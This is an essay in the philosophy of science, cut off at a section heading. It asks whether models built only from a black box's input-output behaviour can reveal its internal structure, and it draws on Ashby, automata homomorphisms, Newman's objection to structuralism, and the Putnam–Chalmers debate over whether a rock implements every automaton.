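# Whether a Model Built from Behaviour Can Show a System's Hidden Structure

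## Models of systems that cannot be opened

A black box is a system whose inputs an experimenter can set and whose outputs they can record, but whose inside they cannot observe. For example, a psychologist who runs a rat through a maze records its turns but not the events in its brain. Researchers usually build a model with its own internal parts, such as a memory, a grammar or a set of hidden states, and adjust it until it reproduces the behaviour. How much they can then infer about the system's real internal structure is an old problem in engineering, psychology, linguistics and the philosophy of science.

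A small electrical example shows most of the difficulty. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, an early textbook on control in machines and living things, Ashby (1956) took two relays, X and Y. A relay is a switch in which current through a coil closes some contacts and opens others. Suppose a circuit between two terminals conducts when, and only when, both relays are on. The obvious wiring puts a contact of X and a contact of Y one after the other, so that the current has to pass through both.

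Other wirings behave the same way. In one, a contact of X comes first and the path then forks. One branch has a contact of Y, and the other has a second contact of X, which opens when X comes on. When X is off, the first contact blocks the current. When X is on, its second contact is open, so current can pass only through the contact of Y. This circuit also conducts when, and only when, both relays are on. An engineer can keep adding redundant contacts indefinitely. Ashby credited the general result to the mathematician Claude Shannon and concluded, "The behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely."

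The difference between the wirings can matter a good deal. If the first contact of X welds shut, the plain circuit conducts whenever Y is on. The forked circuit conducts whenever Y is on and also whenever X is off, so it passes current even when both relays are off. A repairer could not have predicted from the earlier behaviour which of the two faults to expect.

### The record and what it contains

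The idea of the black box came from practical problems like this. In one of Ashby's examples, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective, and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. He thought a clinician testing the speech of a patient with brain damage faced the same problem, as did a child learning to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

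The experimenter first has to choose which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch, since any real system has an indefinitely large number of both. All the data then take the form of a chronological list of input and output states, which Ashby called the protocol. For a box that has dropped from a flying saucer, it might begin like this: at 11.18 the experimenter did nothing and the box hummed at 240 cycles a second; at 11.19 he pushed over a switch and the note rose to 480; at 11.20 he accidentally pushed a button and the box became 20°C hotter. A psychiatric interview produces the same kind of record, with questions as inputs and answers as outputs.

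The experimenter then looks for regularities. In Ashby's worked example, the box has two inputs (α and β) and four outputs (f, g, h and j), and the protocol runs for seventeen steps. Output h appears under input α three times, and each time the next output is j. Sorting all the steps this way gives a small table.

| Present output | Next output under α | Next output under β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
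| g | j | not observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

No combination of input and output ever had two different successors, so the box is determinate as far as the record shows, and the table predicts it from step to step. One cell will stay empty, because g occurred only at the start and no input in the table brings it back. If the successors had varied, the experimenter could have settled for predicting averages or watched more variables. A chemist, for example, may find that a reaction becomes predictable once he allows for traces of chloride.

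Ashby concluded from this procedure that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, everything anyone can learn from the box is a re-coding of the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". The table is one such re-coding. It arranges the list of seventeen steps more usefully but adds no information.

The same record is compatible with many wirings, so anyone who makes a statement about the wiring has added a premise from elsewhere, not just re-coded the record. Ashby allowed for such premises, which he called "borrowed" knowledge, and noted that experimenters often have experience of other boxes of the same class. An engineer who knows that a factory makes only the plain two-contact circuit can validly infer the wiring of one of its sealed units from the unit's behaviour, but the inference depends on knowing what the factory makes.

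Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if no input-output experiment can tell them apart. The two relay circuits are equivalent as long as the experimenter can only switch the relays on and off and test for a current, and no contact fails. Equivalence therefore depends on the chosen inputs and outputs. Weighing both boxes on a sensitive scale might tell them apart, since one contains an extra contact.

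### Filling the box

The philosopher Mario Bunge used the term "black-box theory" for any theory whose variables are all external. Like a table of inputs and outputs, such a theory does not describe the inside of the system. Some external variables, such as the colour of a body, are directly observable, while others, such as temperature, have to be measured indirectly. His examples included thermodynamics and stimulus-response psychology, which relates what happens to an animal to what it does next. Other theories add internal, hypothetical variables, such as atomic weight or the elastic strain in a material, to represent what is inside the system.

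Admirers of black-box theories praise them for their generality and for excluding doubtful entities, which at different times have included atoms and the will. Bunge built a general mathematical theory of this type, in which the response depends on the whole course of the input, to find out what the approach could and could not do. The theory applied to any physical, biological or social system that interacts with its surroundings. He called it superficial because it ignored the structure of the box, which is also why it applied so widely.

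People sometimes model a system from its inputs and outputs alone, even when they could look inside, because their purpose does not require the internal details. The Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference work on systems theory, gives the example of a city as a source of pollution. Anyone could trace each load of fuel to a particular building and chimney, but the total amount of fuel entering the city is enough to estimate the carbon dioxide that leaves it.

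From here on, a behavioural model means a model with internal states or parts that its maker has built and tested only on a system's inputs and outputs. Such a model fills the box, in Bunge's terms, but its standing is uncertain because all the evidence for its parts comes from outside the box.

Such a model may or may not capture the system's mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, recent philosophy of science holds that a mechanism explains what a whole does by the organisation and activities of its components. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists causation, decomposition into parts, and organisation as the core concepts. Taken together, these accounts describe a mechanism as the parts of a system, what they do, and the causal organisation by which they produce its behaviour. In the relay box, these are the coils and contacts,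 the opening and closing of each, and the wiring. The repairer could have predicted the effect of a welded contact from the mechanism, but not from the table of behaviour.

### Two readings of a successful model

People often put hidden parts into a model because they cannot predict the outputs without them. Ashby gave a simple example. A calculator is about to produce a 1 or a 2, depending on the direction of magnetisation at one spot on a tape, which depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape predicts the result from the machine's present state, but one who cannot see it has to use what happened to the switch, and will insist that the machine has a memory.

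The second observer now has a behavioural model with one hidden part, a stored item that the switch sets and the calculator later reads. The model predicts perfectly and can be interpreted in two ways.

On the realist reading, the model's parts and relations correspond to parts and causal relations of the system, at a stated level of description. The stored item stands for something in the calculator that the switch altered and that has stayed altered since. On the instrumentalist reading, people value the model for its correct predictions and do not claim that its parts correspond to anything. "Memory" is then shorthand for a rule about past inputs, and anyone who asks where it sits in the machine has misunderstood the word.

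Ashby leaned towards the second. He wrote that memory is a concept that an observer "invokes to fill in the gap" left by an unobservable part. His two observers do not really disagree, since one is describing the calculator with its tape and the other the calculator without it. He also warned against treating memory as an object. Suppose a friend's dog cringes when a car goes by, and the friend explains that a car ran it over six months ago. It is natural to say that the dog "has" a memory, then to think of the memory as a thing the dog has, like a patch of black hair, and then to look for it.

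The calculator is an awkward example for that warning, though, because it contained a tape whose magnetisation matched the observer's stored item one for one. A search for a counterpart to the hidden part of the model would have succeeded. But the observer had no grounds for saying what sort of thing the counterpart was, since a relay that latched in one of two positions would have produced the same record. The behaviour supported only the claim that some lasting trace existed, and even that claim relies on outside knowledge that an event ten minutes ago affects a machine now only through something that lasts in between. A behavioural model can evidently describe hidden structure in one respect and only predict behaviour in another, and sweeping verdicts either way tend to hide this.

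The readings also differ in what counts as a mistake. A predictive device only has to get every output right, but a picture can do that and still be false. For example, a diagram of the plain relay circuit would be false if it were attached to the box with the forked one. A true picture, however, supports conclusions that a predictive device does not, about faults, repairs and the effects of changing a part. Linguists have argued over the same choice for grammars. Some think a grammar describes knowledge in the speaker's mind, and others think it summarises the sentences that speakers accept.

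An instrumentalist about a model can still accept that the box has something inside. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville went further than instrumentalism requires. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, quotes him as holding that the box is a concept with no substance and no inside, an "explanatory principle" that an observer brings to the behaviour. But Nizami points out that Glanville also wrote of the box as having a mechanism. Nizami himself assumes that some physical system must be producing whatever the observer records, which seems right for anything an experimenter can prod. The dispute worth having presupposes such a system and is about whether the model's parts match what is inside it.

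### What a claim about the inside has to answer

Someone who offers a behavioural model as a picture of a system should first say which features of the two correspond. "The model has the same structure as the system" can mean several things, as Ashby's own text shows. Directly after arguing that behaviour does not fix the connections, he wrote that the table drawn from the protocol identifies the mechanism "up to an isomorphism", which he glossed as similarity of pattern. Both statements can be true only if "pattern" means the pattern of transitions between states, such as h to j under α, rather than the pattern of wires. The level of description also matters. An electrician and a mechanic would draw different diagrams of the connections in an ordinary radio set, because an insulator joins two parts mechanically but not electrically.

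Behaviourally equivalent systems cannot be told apart by the record of their behaviour, so the grounds for believing in one particular internal structure have to come from elsewhere. People commonly appeal to a model's simplicity, its success with cases not used to build it, or what they already know about similar systems. The plain relay circuit is simpler than the forked one, but a box may still contain the forked one. Conant and Ashby (1970) took a much bolder view of what success and simplicity can establish. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they claimed to show, under very broad conditions, that any regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. Their theorem concerns devices that control a system, so applying it to a model that only predicts one would take a further argument.

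Opening the relay box settles how it is wired. E. F. Moore, whose 1956 theorems set exact limits on what experiments on sealed machines can reveal, himself called the ban on looking inside "somewhat artificial", in a passage that Nizami quotes. Ashby doubted that looking inside settles things in general. He observed that a bicycle seems to hide nothing, since every link between pedal and wheel is visible, but the forces that hold the particles of metal together are not. He went on to say that all real objects are black boxes. That overstates the case, because opening a box gives experimenters new places to act and measure, so they can rule out mechanisms that the old record allowed, even if every part is itself a black box.

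A harder case is a system whose every part can be inspected. Nizami mentions computer programs that have become black boxes to their own creators, although the creators can still read the code. An artificial neural network is such a program, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of values set by training. Its makers can read every value, change any of them and observe the effect, but they may still not know the steps by which it reaches an answer.

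## What it means for a model to share a system's structure

The word "isomorphism" comes from the Greek for "equal form". Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, notes that English writers of the early nineteenth century used it for substances that crystallise in the same or similar shapes. Mathematicians later gave it an exact sense. Ashby introduced it with everyday pairs, such as a photographic negative and its print, or an accurate map and the countryside it shows. The print reverses the negative's light and dark, but squares stay squares and parallel lines stay parallel. In both pairs, the elements of one thing can be matched with the elements of the other so that certain relations hold in both.

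### Matching the states of two machines

For a machine, the elements are its states and the relations are the transitions between them. Suppose that machine 1 takes one input at a time. Let next₁(s, i) be the state that follows state s when input i arrives, and let out₁(s) be the output that the machine shows in state s. Machine 2 has the same inputs and outputs, and its own rules next₂ and out₂. A homomorphism from machine 1 to machine 2 is a function h that gives every state of machine 1 a partner in machine 2, so that for every state s and input i:

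h(next₁(s, i)) = next₂(h(s), i)

out₁(s) = out₂(h(s))

The first equation means that letting machine 1 take a step and then looking up the partner of its new state gives the same result as looking up the partner of its current state and then letting machine 2 take the step. The second equation means that a state and its partner show the same output.

A homomorphism may map several states to the same state, merging them. If it pairs the states one to one, with none left over on either side, it is an isomorphism, and the mapping also works in reverse. Ashby's definition is slightly broader because the mapping can rename inputs and outputs as well as states.

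Now take a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and counts the 1s modulo 4, returning to 0 after 3. It has four states; a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 advances it by one. Its only display is a lamp that shows "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. A simpler machine, the parity machine, has two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and each 1 it reads switches its state. Let the partner of the counter's state q be q mod 2, the remainder after dividing q by 2.

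| Counter's state | Its next state after a 1 | Output | Partner in the parity machine | Partner's next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | odd | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | odd | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the counter's state and its partner lead to next states that are also partners, so the matching is a homomorphism. If both machines start at 0 and receive the same string, they begin in partner states, and each input moves them to another pair of partner states. Partners show the same output, so the machines' outputs agree however long the string is.

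The parity machine is therefore a perfect behavioural model of the counter. It is also the reduced machine, meaning the one with the fewest states that behaves this way. But it is not isomorphic to the counter, because its two states cannot be paired one-to-one with the counter's four. The counter is in different states after no 1s and after two 1s, while the parity machine is in the same state after both. If an engineer wires a bell to ring whenever the counter returns to 0, the parity machine cannot predict exactly when it will ring.

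Only some ways of merging states let an observer predict which merged state comes next. Suppose an observer could tell only whether the counter was in its lower half (0 or 1) or its upper half (2 or 3). From the lower half, a 1 would sometimes leave it there and sometimes take it to the upper half. Ashby wrote that an observer in this position would call the machine indeterminate and look for finer distinctions. Merging the states into odd and even avoids this problem. Ashby pointed out that the same merging works for multiplication. Someone who knows only that odd times odd is odd, and that every other product is even, has knowledge that is complete in itself, though it covers very little of multiplication.

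A behavioural model can also have too many states. A counter modulo 6 with the same odd-or-even lamp behaves identically to the counter modulo 4. Six 1s return the modulo 6 counter to its starting state but not the modulo 4 counter, and four 1s do the reverse, so there is no homomorphism between them in either direction. They share only the parity machine, which is a simplified version of each. Ashby thought that models in biology usually have this looser relation to their subjects, in which a simplification of the model is isomorphic with a simplification of the system. A tin mouse can be a satisfactory model of a living mouse if one ignores the tin and the protein. He judged a model more realistic the less it and the system had to be simplified.

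### The wheel and the circuit

Ashby's most detailed example of isomorphism was a pair of machines, one mechanical and one electrical. In the mechanical one, an operator turns an axle, which twists a spring, which turns a heavy wheel. The wheel dips into a trough of liquid, where friction slows it in proportion to its speed, and a dial shows how far it has turned. In the electrical one, the operator sets a voltage across a coil, resistor and capacitor in series, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. If the components have suitable values and both machines start from rest, applying any sequence of settings to both produces the same readings on their dials. Ashby wrote that, with their middle parts covered, the two are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests".

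The reason is that both machines obey an equation of the same form:

a z″ + b z′ + c z = w

The input, on a suitable scale, is w, and the output is z. The output changes at rate z′, and z′ changes at rate z″. For the wheel, a is its inertia, b the friction and c the stiffness of the spring. For the circuit, a is the coil's inductance, b the resistance, and c is 1 divided by the capacitance. A state of either machine consists of two numbers, because the dial reading alone does not determine what happens next. The wheel's angle corresponds to the circuit's accumulated charge, and the wheel's speed corresponds to the current.

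Engineers use such correspondences. If the wheel is too massive to test or has not been built yet, an electrician can build the circuit and read the answer off the meter, or a mathematician can solve the equation.

In this example, even the parts correspond. The spring matches the capacitor, the wheel matches the coil, and the liquid matches the resistor. But the identical readings do not guarantee this. An engineer could replace the spring with two stiffer, light springs, joined end to end, that together twist as easily as the old one. The readings would stay the same, but the parts would no longer match one to one.

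### Why the same transitions allow different connections

Ashby's claim that behaviour identifies a mechanism "up to an isomorphism" concerns its states, and matching states leaves far more freedom than matching parts.

Suppose a system has two variables, x and y, that can each take three values, giving nine states. If we rename the states, we can assign the nine new names in any order. We have less freedom if we rename the variables and their values. For example, the new names of (x₂, y₃) and (x₃, y₁) determine the new name of (x₂, y₁), which takes its x value from the first and its y value from the second. Renaming the variables preserves the pattern of which variable acts directly on which, but renaming the states can destroy it.

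Ashby gave an algebraic example in which this happens. At each step, a system's two variables change as follows:

new x = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y

new y = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

Each variable plainly affects the other. Now describe the same system by the difference u = x − y and the sum v = x + y. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives:

new u = −u

new v = v + v²

In this description neither variable affects the other. Every pair (x, y) corresponds to exactly one pair (u, v), so the two systems are isomorphic. Yet a diagram of the first has arrows running both ways between its variables, while a diagram of the second has none. Physicists often make such changes of variable because independent variables are easier to handle.

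An experimenter who infers connections from a table of transitions therefore has to assume that the dials show the quantities the machine's parts carry.

Even the pattern of transitions covers only the states that the experimenter can tell apart. Someone who tabulates the lamp on the modulo-4 counter will arrive at the parity machine, which is isomorphic to what they can see of the counter but not to the counter itself. Ashby accepted this. He thought that a single real object gives rise to a different system for each observer who draws different distinctions, and that science is "not immediately concerned with discovering what the system 'really' is". His position is consistent, but it does not address whether the box contains two states or four.

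### Hertz's images

The physicist Heinrich Hertz gave an influential account of what a scientific image must share with its object in his *Principles of Mechanics* (1894). The consequences that follow from the image in thought must be images of the consequences that follow from the object in nature. The philosopher Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, quotes Hertz's terms for these two kinds of consequence, "intellectually necessary consequences" and "naturally necessary consequences".

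Applied to machines, this is the first of the two equations for a homomorphism. The function h maps things to their images, next₁ is what nature does, and next₂ is what the scientist works out. Hertz added that nobody can know whether images agree with things in any other respect. According to Schiemann, Hertz's teacher Hermann von Helmholtz had already taken a similar view of perception, holding that sensations are signs and resemble the external world as little as a person's name resembles the person.

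The requirement is stricter the more finely one divides the process into steps. Suárez describes a reading by Ibarra and Mormann on which only the end points have to correspond, so the process that leads to a result in the model need not resemble the one that leads to it in nature. A weather model could meet this version if it correctly predicted tomorrow's weather from today's, whatever it did in between.

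Many images of the same thing can meet the requirement, so Hertz proposed three tests for judging them. An image is permissible if it does not contradict the laws of thought. It is correct if its essential relations do not contradict the relations of external things. One image is more appropriate than another if it captures more of the object's essential relations or, when both do this equally well, if it contains fewer superfluous relations.

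The parity machine and the counters modulo 4 and modulo 6 are all permissible, and all three are correct as far as anyone watching the lamp can tell. An observer who sees only the lamp will find the parity machine the most appropriate, since the other two have states that appear to do nothing. Someone who opens the box and finds a counter modulo 4 will judge the six-state model incorrect and the four-state model more appropriate than the parity machine, because the four-state model captures relations that the parity machine leaves out. The outside observer's good reason for preferring the two-state model was therefore not a reason to think that the box had two states.

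### Whether shared structure makes something a model

Some philosophers have gone further and claimed that isomorphism is what makes one thing a representation of another. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argued against this. He accepted that isomorphism is a common means of representation, which scientists use to reason from a model to its target. But he denied that representation consists in isomorphism, and he denied that scientists always use it, since they also rely on similarity or stipulation, for example.

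One of his arguments is that isomorphism and representation have different logical properties. If A is isomorphic to B, then B is isomorphic to A, and everything is isomorphic to itself. But an engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge, while the bridge does not represent the graph and the graph does not represent itself.

Another argument against requiring isomorphism is that people make inaccurate models and also mistake what a model is about. If a model had to be isomorphic to its target, an inaccurate model of the counter would not be a model of the counter, so nobody could call it a bad one.

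Suárez also argued that isomorphism is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. To show that it is not sufficient, philosophers often imagine wind and sea leaving marks on a beach that happen to match a face. Most say the marks do not represent the face, because nobody intended them to. Suárez had earlier argued against necessity using Picasso's *Guernica*, which represents both the pain of the town's inhabitants and the threat of fascism, but cannot correspond one to one with both.

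French (2003), in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, defended isomorphism against these arguments. He answered the point about symmetry by noting that scientists model a thing *as* something, such as a gas as a system of billiard balls, which gives the relation a direction. He also doubted that intention matters as much in science as in art. If the wind carved the equations of relativity into the sand, he argued, it is not obvious that they would represent nothing. In response to the example of *Guernica*, he drew on the philosopher Malcolm Budd, who held that a picture's surface shares structure with the viewer's visual field, but only at a certain level of detail.

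French's main proposal was to weaken isomorphism so that it allows for incomplete knowledge. In his "partial structures", a relation sorts pairs of elements into those that stand in it, those that do not, and those that are undecided. A partial isomorphism matches the elements of two such structures one to one, so that definite cases of a relation holding correspond, as do definite cases of it not holding. He applied the idea to Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, which combined classical and quantum physics inconsistently. In classical physics an orbiting electron should radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus, but Bohr postulated that in its lowest state it does not. French would put these poorly understood states among the undecided relations.

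This definition requires both sides to have the same gaps, because if all the definite answers correspond, the undecided ones must too. That may suit the use French mentions, between a theoretical model and a model of some data, but the definition cannot relate a model with gaps to a system whose relations are all definite. Because the matching is one to one, it also cannot connect the counter with the parity machine.

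A homomorphism does map the counter onto the parity machine, but none runs the other way, because two 1s return the parity machine to its starting state and leave the counter in a different one. In 2006, Andreas Bartels defended an account of representation based on homomorphism and claimed that a suitably weakened version could also deal with misrepresentation. Pero and Suárez reply in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism* that it cannot. The ordinary definition certainly cannot deal with it. If someone proposes a counter modulo 3 as a model of the counter modulo 4, no homomorphism connects the two, but the proposal is still about the modulo 4 counter, even though it is wrong.

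These objections are much weaker if structure is meant to explain only a model's success. Ghins takes this view in *The structural view of representation*. He treats representation as something a user does in a context, and argues that an isomorphism or homomorphism is necessary but not sufficient for doing it successfully. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, likewise says that theories about objective relations and theories about use only appear to conflict.

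One of Suárez's own examples supports a distinction between what a model represents and how useful it is. Suppose someone stipulates that a sheet of paper represents the sea and two pens on it represent ships. The pens can cross and collide, so the person can infer that the ships might collide too. If they had stipulated instead that the paper represents the ships and the pens the sea, they would have learned much less. Stipulation settles what the pens represent in both cases, but the first arrangement is more useful, and the obvious explanation is that ships can stand in some of the same relations to each other as the pens.

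Someone who builds a behavioural model has already said which system it is about, so most of Suárez's arguments do not count against their further claim that the model is a picture of that system. The argument from misrepresentation even helps make sense of this claim, since a picture is false when the system lacks the relations the picture attributes to it.

### Elements, relations and level

A claim of shared structure is definite only if the person making it says which elements they are matching. A topographic map has a key that does this. Isaac contrasts such a map with an oil painting, where the elements might be patches of colour, points or brushstrokes, and where it is unclear whether the varying thickness of the paint represents anything.

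Anyone who claims an isomorphism also has to say which relations the matching preserves. The whole numbers and the fractions are isomorphic if all that matters is how many there are, because mathematicians can pair them off one to one. They are not isomorphic if order matters, because there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Isaac concludes that a claim of isomorphism is underspecified until someone states the structure to be preserved. If the relations are left open, the claim may concern only the number of elements, an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928.

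The level of description matters because a model can match a system's states without matching its parts. An engineer could build the modulo-4 counter from two relays, one that flips at every 1 and another that flips whenever the first goes off. The first relay then holds the parity, and the lamp can be wired straight to it. The engineer could instead use four relays in a ring, with exactly one on at any time, so that each 1 switches off the current relay and switches on the next. Both devices go through the same four states in the same order, and the parity machine is a homomorphic image of both. But the parity machine's single stored item corresponds to a single relay only in the first device. In the second, "odd" means that either of two relays is on.

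## Whether shared structure is too easy to find

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the physical world but not what it is like in itself. He reasoned that if someone hears notes of different pitch, whatever reaches the ear must also differ. The causes of the notes therefore form a series ordered by some property, but hearing the notes does not reveal which property. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compared knowledge of structure alone to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

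Someone who says only that a behavioural model shares the structure of a black box describes the pattern of relations among the hidden states without saying what the states or relations are. Newman objected that a claim of this kind is true of almost anything, and some sixty years later two philosophers made a similar objection about computation.

### Newman's objection

Newman counted two collections as having the same structure when they are isomorphic, each with respect to a relation of its own. His objection takes four steps:

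1. What we know about the hidden things is that there is some relation R among them, and that with respect to R they have structure W.
2. We know nothing about R except that it exists. If we knew what R was, we would know something besides structure.
3. In Russell's own logic, any condition on pairs of things defines a relation, even one that simply lists the pairs.
4. In any collection of the right size, we can list pairs that form structure W.

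The claim in step 1 therefore holds for every collection of the right size, so we learn from it only how many things there are.

For example, Newman imagined a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. We can number any four coins and define a relation N that holds only between coins 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. If we pair A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4, the coins have the same structure as the society.

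Four coins make six pairs, and a two-way relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 64 such relations on the coins. Three of them form a ring. These three exist whatever the coins are made of and wherever they lie, so the claim that some relation arranges the coins in a ring must be true. By contrast, the claim that acquaintance arranges these people in a ring would be false if A had met C. Newman concluded that the only important statements about structure are about the structure that a definite relation sets up.

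Under Newman's objection, the claim that a behavioural model shares a system's hidden structure still amounts to slightly more than a claim about how many things the system contains. Philosophers sometimes state a theory's structural content by replacing each term for something hidden with "some", which gives the theory's Ramsey sentence. For a box with a lamp, the sentence would be "there are some states, and some way of passing between them, such that the lamp behaves in this way". The blog post *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that Newman did not reduce such a sentence to a condition on number alone, since the sentence also requires the observable part of the theory to be right. It also argues that the sentence has no structural content beyond those two conditions. On this account, someone who claims that "some" hidden structure matches their model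 has claimed only that the model predicts correctly and that the box contains enough things to serve as its states, and an instrumentalist could accept nearly all of that.

### Restricting the relations

Newman argued that a trivial relation can still fit a claimed structure even if R must be a real relation. That requirement would exclude N, whose only property is that it holds between the coins it holds between. Newman called such relations "fictitious". His example uses four events. Suppose that we know one structure for them and use our map of it to name them a, α, β and γ. Someone then claims that the events also form a star, with the first related to each of the others and no other pairs related. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" fits this claim, because a is a Latin letter and the rest are Greek. This relation is trivial, but it is defined by more than a list of the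 pairs it holds between.

That relation depends on our labels, so a defender could exclude all relations of that kind. Newman expected that excluding unwanted relations one class at a time would fail, which would leave the defender saying that R must be an important relation. But if we know only which pairs each relation connects, we cannot judge which relation is more important.

His own repair was to admit that we directly understand what it means for two unperceived events to be causally next to each other, a relation he called "causal proximity". The claim that events have structure W with respect to causal proximity can be false, so it is worth making. But we then know something about the hidden world besides its structure. We also have to learn the relation from our own experiences and then extend it to the insides of atoms. And a theorist who admits one piece of direct knowledge needs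 a reason for refusing others.

Russell accepted the force of the objection. According to Isaac, he wrote to Newman in 1928 and offered "co-punctuality", a relation that might hold among experiences and that people can also perceive. The details of his response are in dispute because Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not". Also in 1928, Rudolf Carnap relied on relations that are the same in experience and in the world. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some relations are more natural than others. Isaac sees Russell, Carnap and Lewis's followers as conceding Newman's main point, that knowledge of structure alone is not enough.

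*What Naturalness Measures* (2026), a cosmology paper, offers a more recent reply. It looks for structure shared by all the descriptions that fit the data, and argues that this structure escapes the objection because it is tied to a measurement. The argument is reasonable for structure in the data. But the only measurements of a black box are its inputs and outputs, so structure tied to them belongs to the behaviour that every rival model already reproduces.

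### The rock and the wall

People who build behavioural models usually name the relation they mean, which is that one state follows another and is caused by it. This seems to be the kind of relation Newman asked for. But they may still leave open which physical conditions of the system count as its states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam relied on this freedom in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton that takes no input. Such an automaton is a finite list of states with a rule for which state follows which.

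*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's proof, which assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks are always affecting it. Putnam took a seven-minute period starting at 12:00 and let s₁ be the set of all total states the object passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on. Since no total state recurs, the sets do not overlap.

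Putnam then chose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He defined physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. If its states are grouped differently, the same rock runs the modulo-4 counter with an input that is always 1.

| Minute beginning | Rock's state | State of the alternating automaton | State of the modulo-4 counter |
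|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | 0 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | 1 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | 2 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | 3 |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | 0 |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | 1 |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | 2 |

The proof depends on how Putnam grouped the rock's states. He put s₁ and s₃ together only because the automaton is in state A at both times. The sequence of seven different states came from the rock, and he took everything else from the automaton, just as the list of pairs in the relation N came from the society and not from the coins.

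Putnam had once defended the view that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that a rock has a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes the appendix as his public break with that view.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of movements among the wall's molecules is isomorphic with the program's formal structure. He added that a big enough wall would run any program.

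### Requiring the right response to other circumstances

Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock has the wrong counterfactuals, meaning facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. To implement a rule that B follows A, a system has to go into b whenever it is in a, not just on the occasions recorded. Many people's first reaction is instead that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state. Chalmers did not rely on this reply because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such combinations.

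The rock fails in two ways. If a gust of wind had struck it at 12:01, it might have entered a condition that belongs to neither group. And if the automaton has further states, such as a C that leads to D, the grouping assigns none of the rock's conditions to them. The rock has matched only one run of the automaton, which Chalmers called a trace.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied with a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program over a finite period. He did not try to defend Putnam's conclusion about the brain. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes his "Dancing with Pixies" argument, which starts from Putnam's and aims to show that computational theories of mind lead to panpsychism, the view that minds are everywhere. Even if a trace is enough for that argument, it is not enough for a picture of a mechanism, which should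 support conclusions about inputs that never arrived and contacts that never welded shut. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the related point that computers are useful only because they respond reliably in circumstances other than the actual ones.

But the counterfactual requirement is easy to meet for automata without input. Chalmers showed that a system needs only a clock, which is any part that passes reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone sets it. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on a rock as the dial. With the dial at its first setting, the clock's states stand for the states that the automaton goes through from its actual starting point. If that run misses any of the automaton's states, the second setting covers a run that starts from one of them, and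 so on until every state is covered. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never occur.

Chalmers concluded that automata without input have too little structure to be interesting. Their states can only follow one another in lines that end in loops. Input allows the sequence to branch, but a clock's sequence does not branch, because the clock does the same thing whatever input arrives.

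Putnam also claimed that any system with the right input-output behaviour realises every automaton that has this behaviour. If so, a correct behavioural model could never be wrong about a system's internal structure. Chalmers replied that Putnam's grouping of physical states covers only the inputs that actually arrived. He then found that adding a small part that keeps a complete record of the system's inputs largely restores Putnam's result.

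The odd-or-even counters show why shared structure can be too easy to find. If the parity machine prints every digit it reads on an attached paper tape, we can sort the possible tapes into four groups by the number of 1s on them, modulo 4. Reading a 1 always moves the tape to the next group, reading a 0 leaves it in the same group, and the lamp shows "odd" in the groups for 1 and 3. With this grouping, the machine implements the modulo-4 counter for any input. If we sort the tapes modulo 6 instead, the same machine implements the modulo-6 counter. Each way of sorting is a homomorphism from the machine with the tape to one of the counters.

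Yet no part of this machine counts to four or six. An engineer who wanted a bell to ring at every fourth 1 would have to add a device to read the tape and count. Chalmers's own example was a machine that always prints zero. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and then prints zero regardless, which he found counterintuitive. He considered requiring every hidden state to contribute to the output, but doubted that this would work, because the calculations in a machine that really does test for primes make no difference to its output either.

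An outside observer can gather evidence for counterfactuals of this sort by testing how a black box responds to many different inputs. In the tape example, however, even knowing all of these counterfactuals would not distinguish the modulo-4 counter from the modulo-6 counter.

### Requiring separate parts

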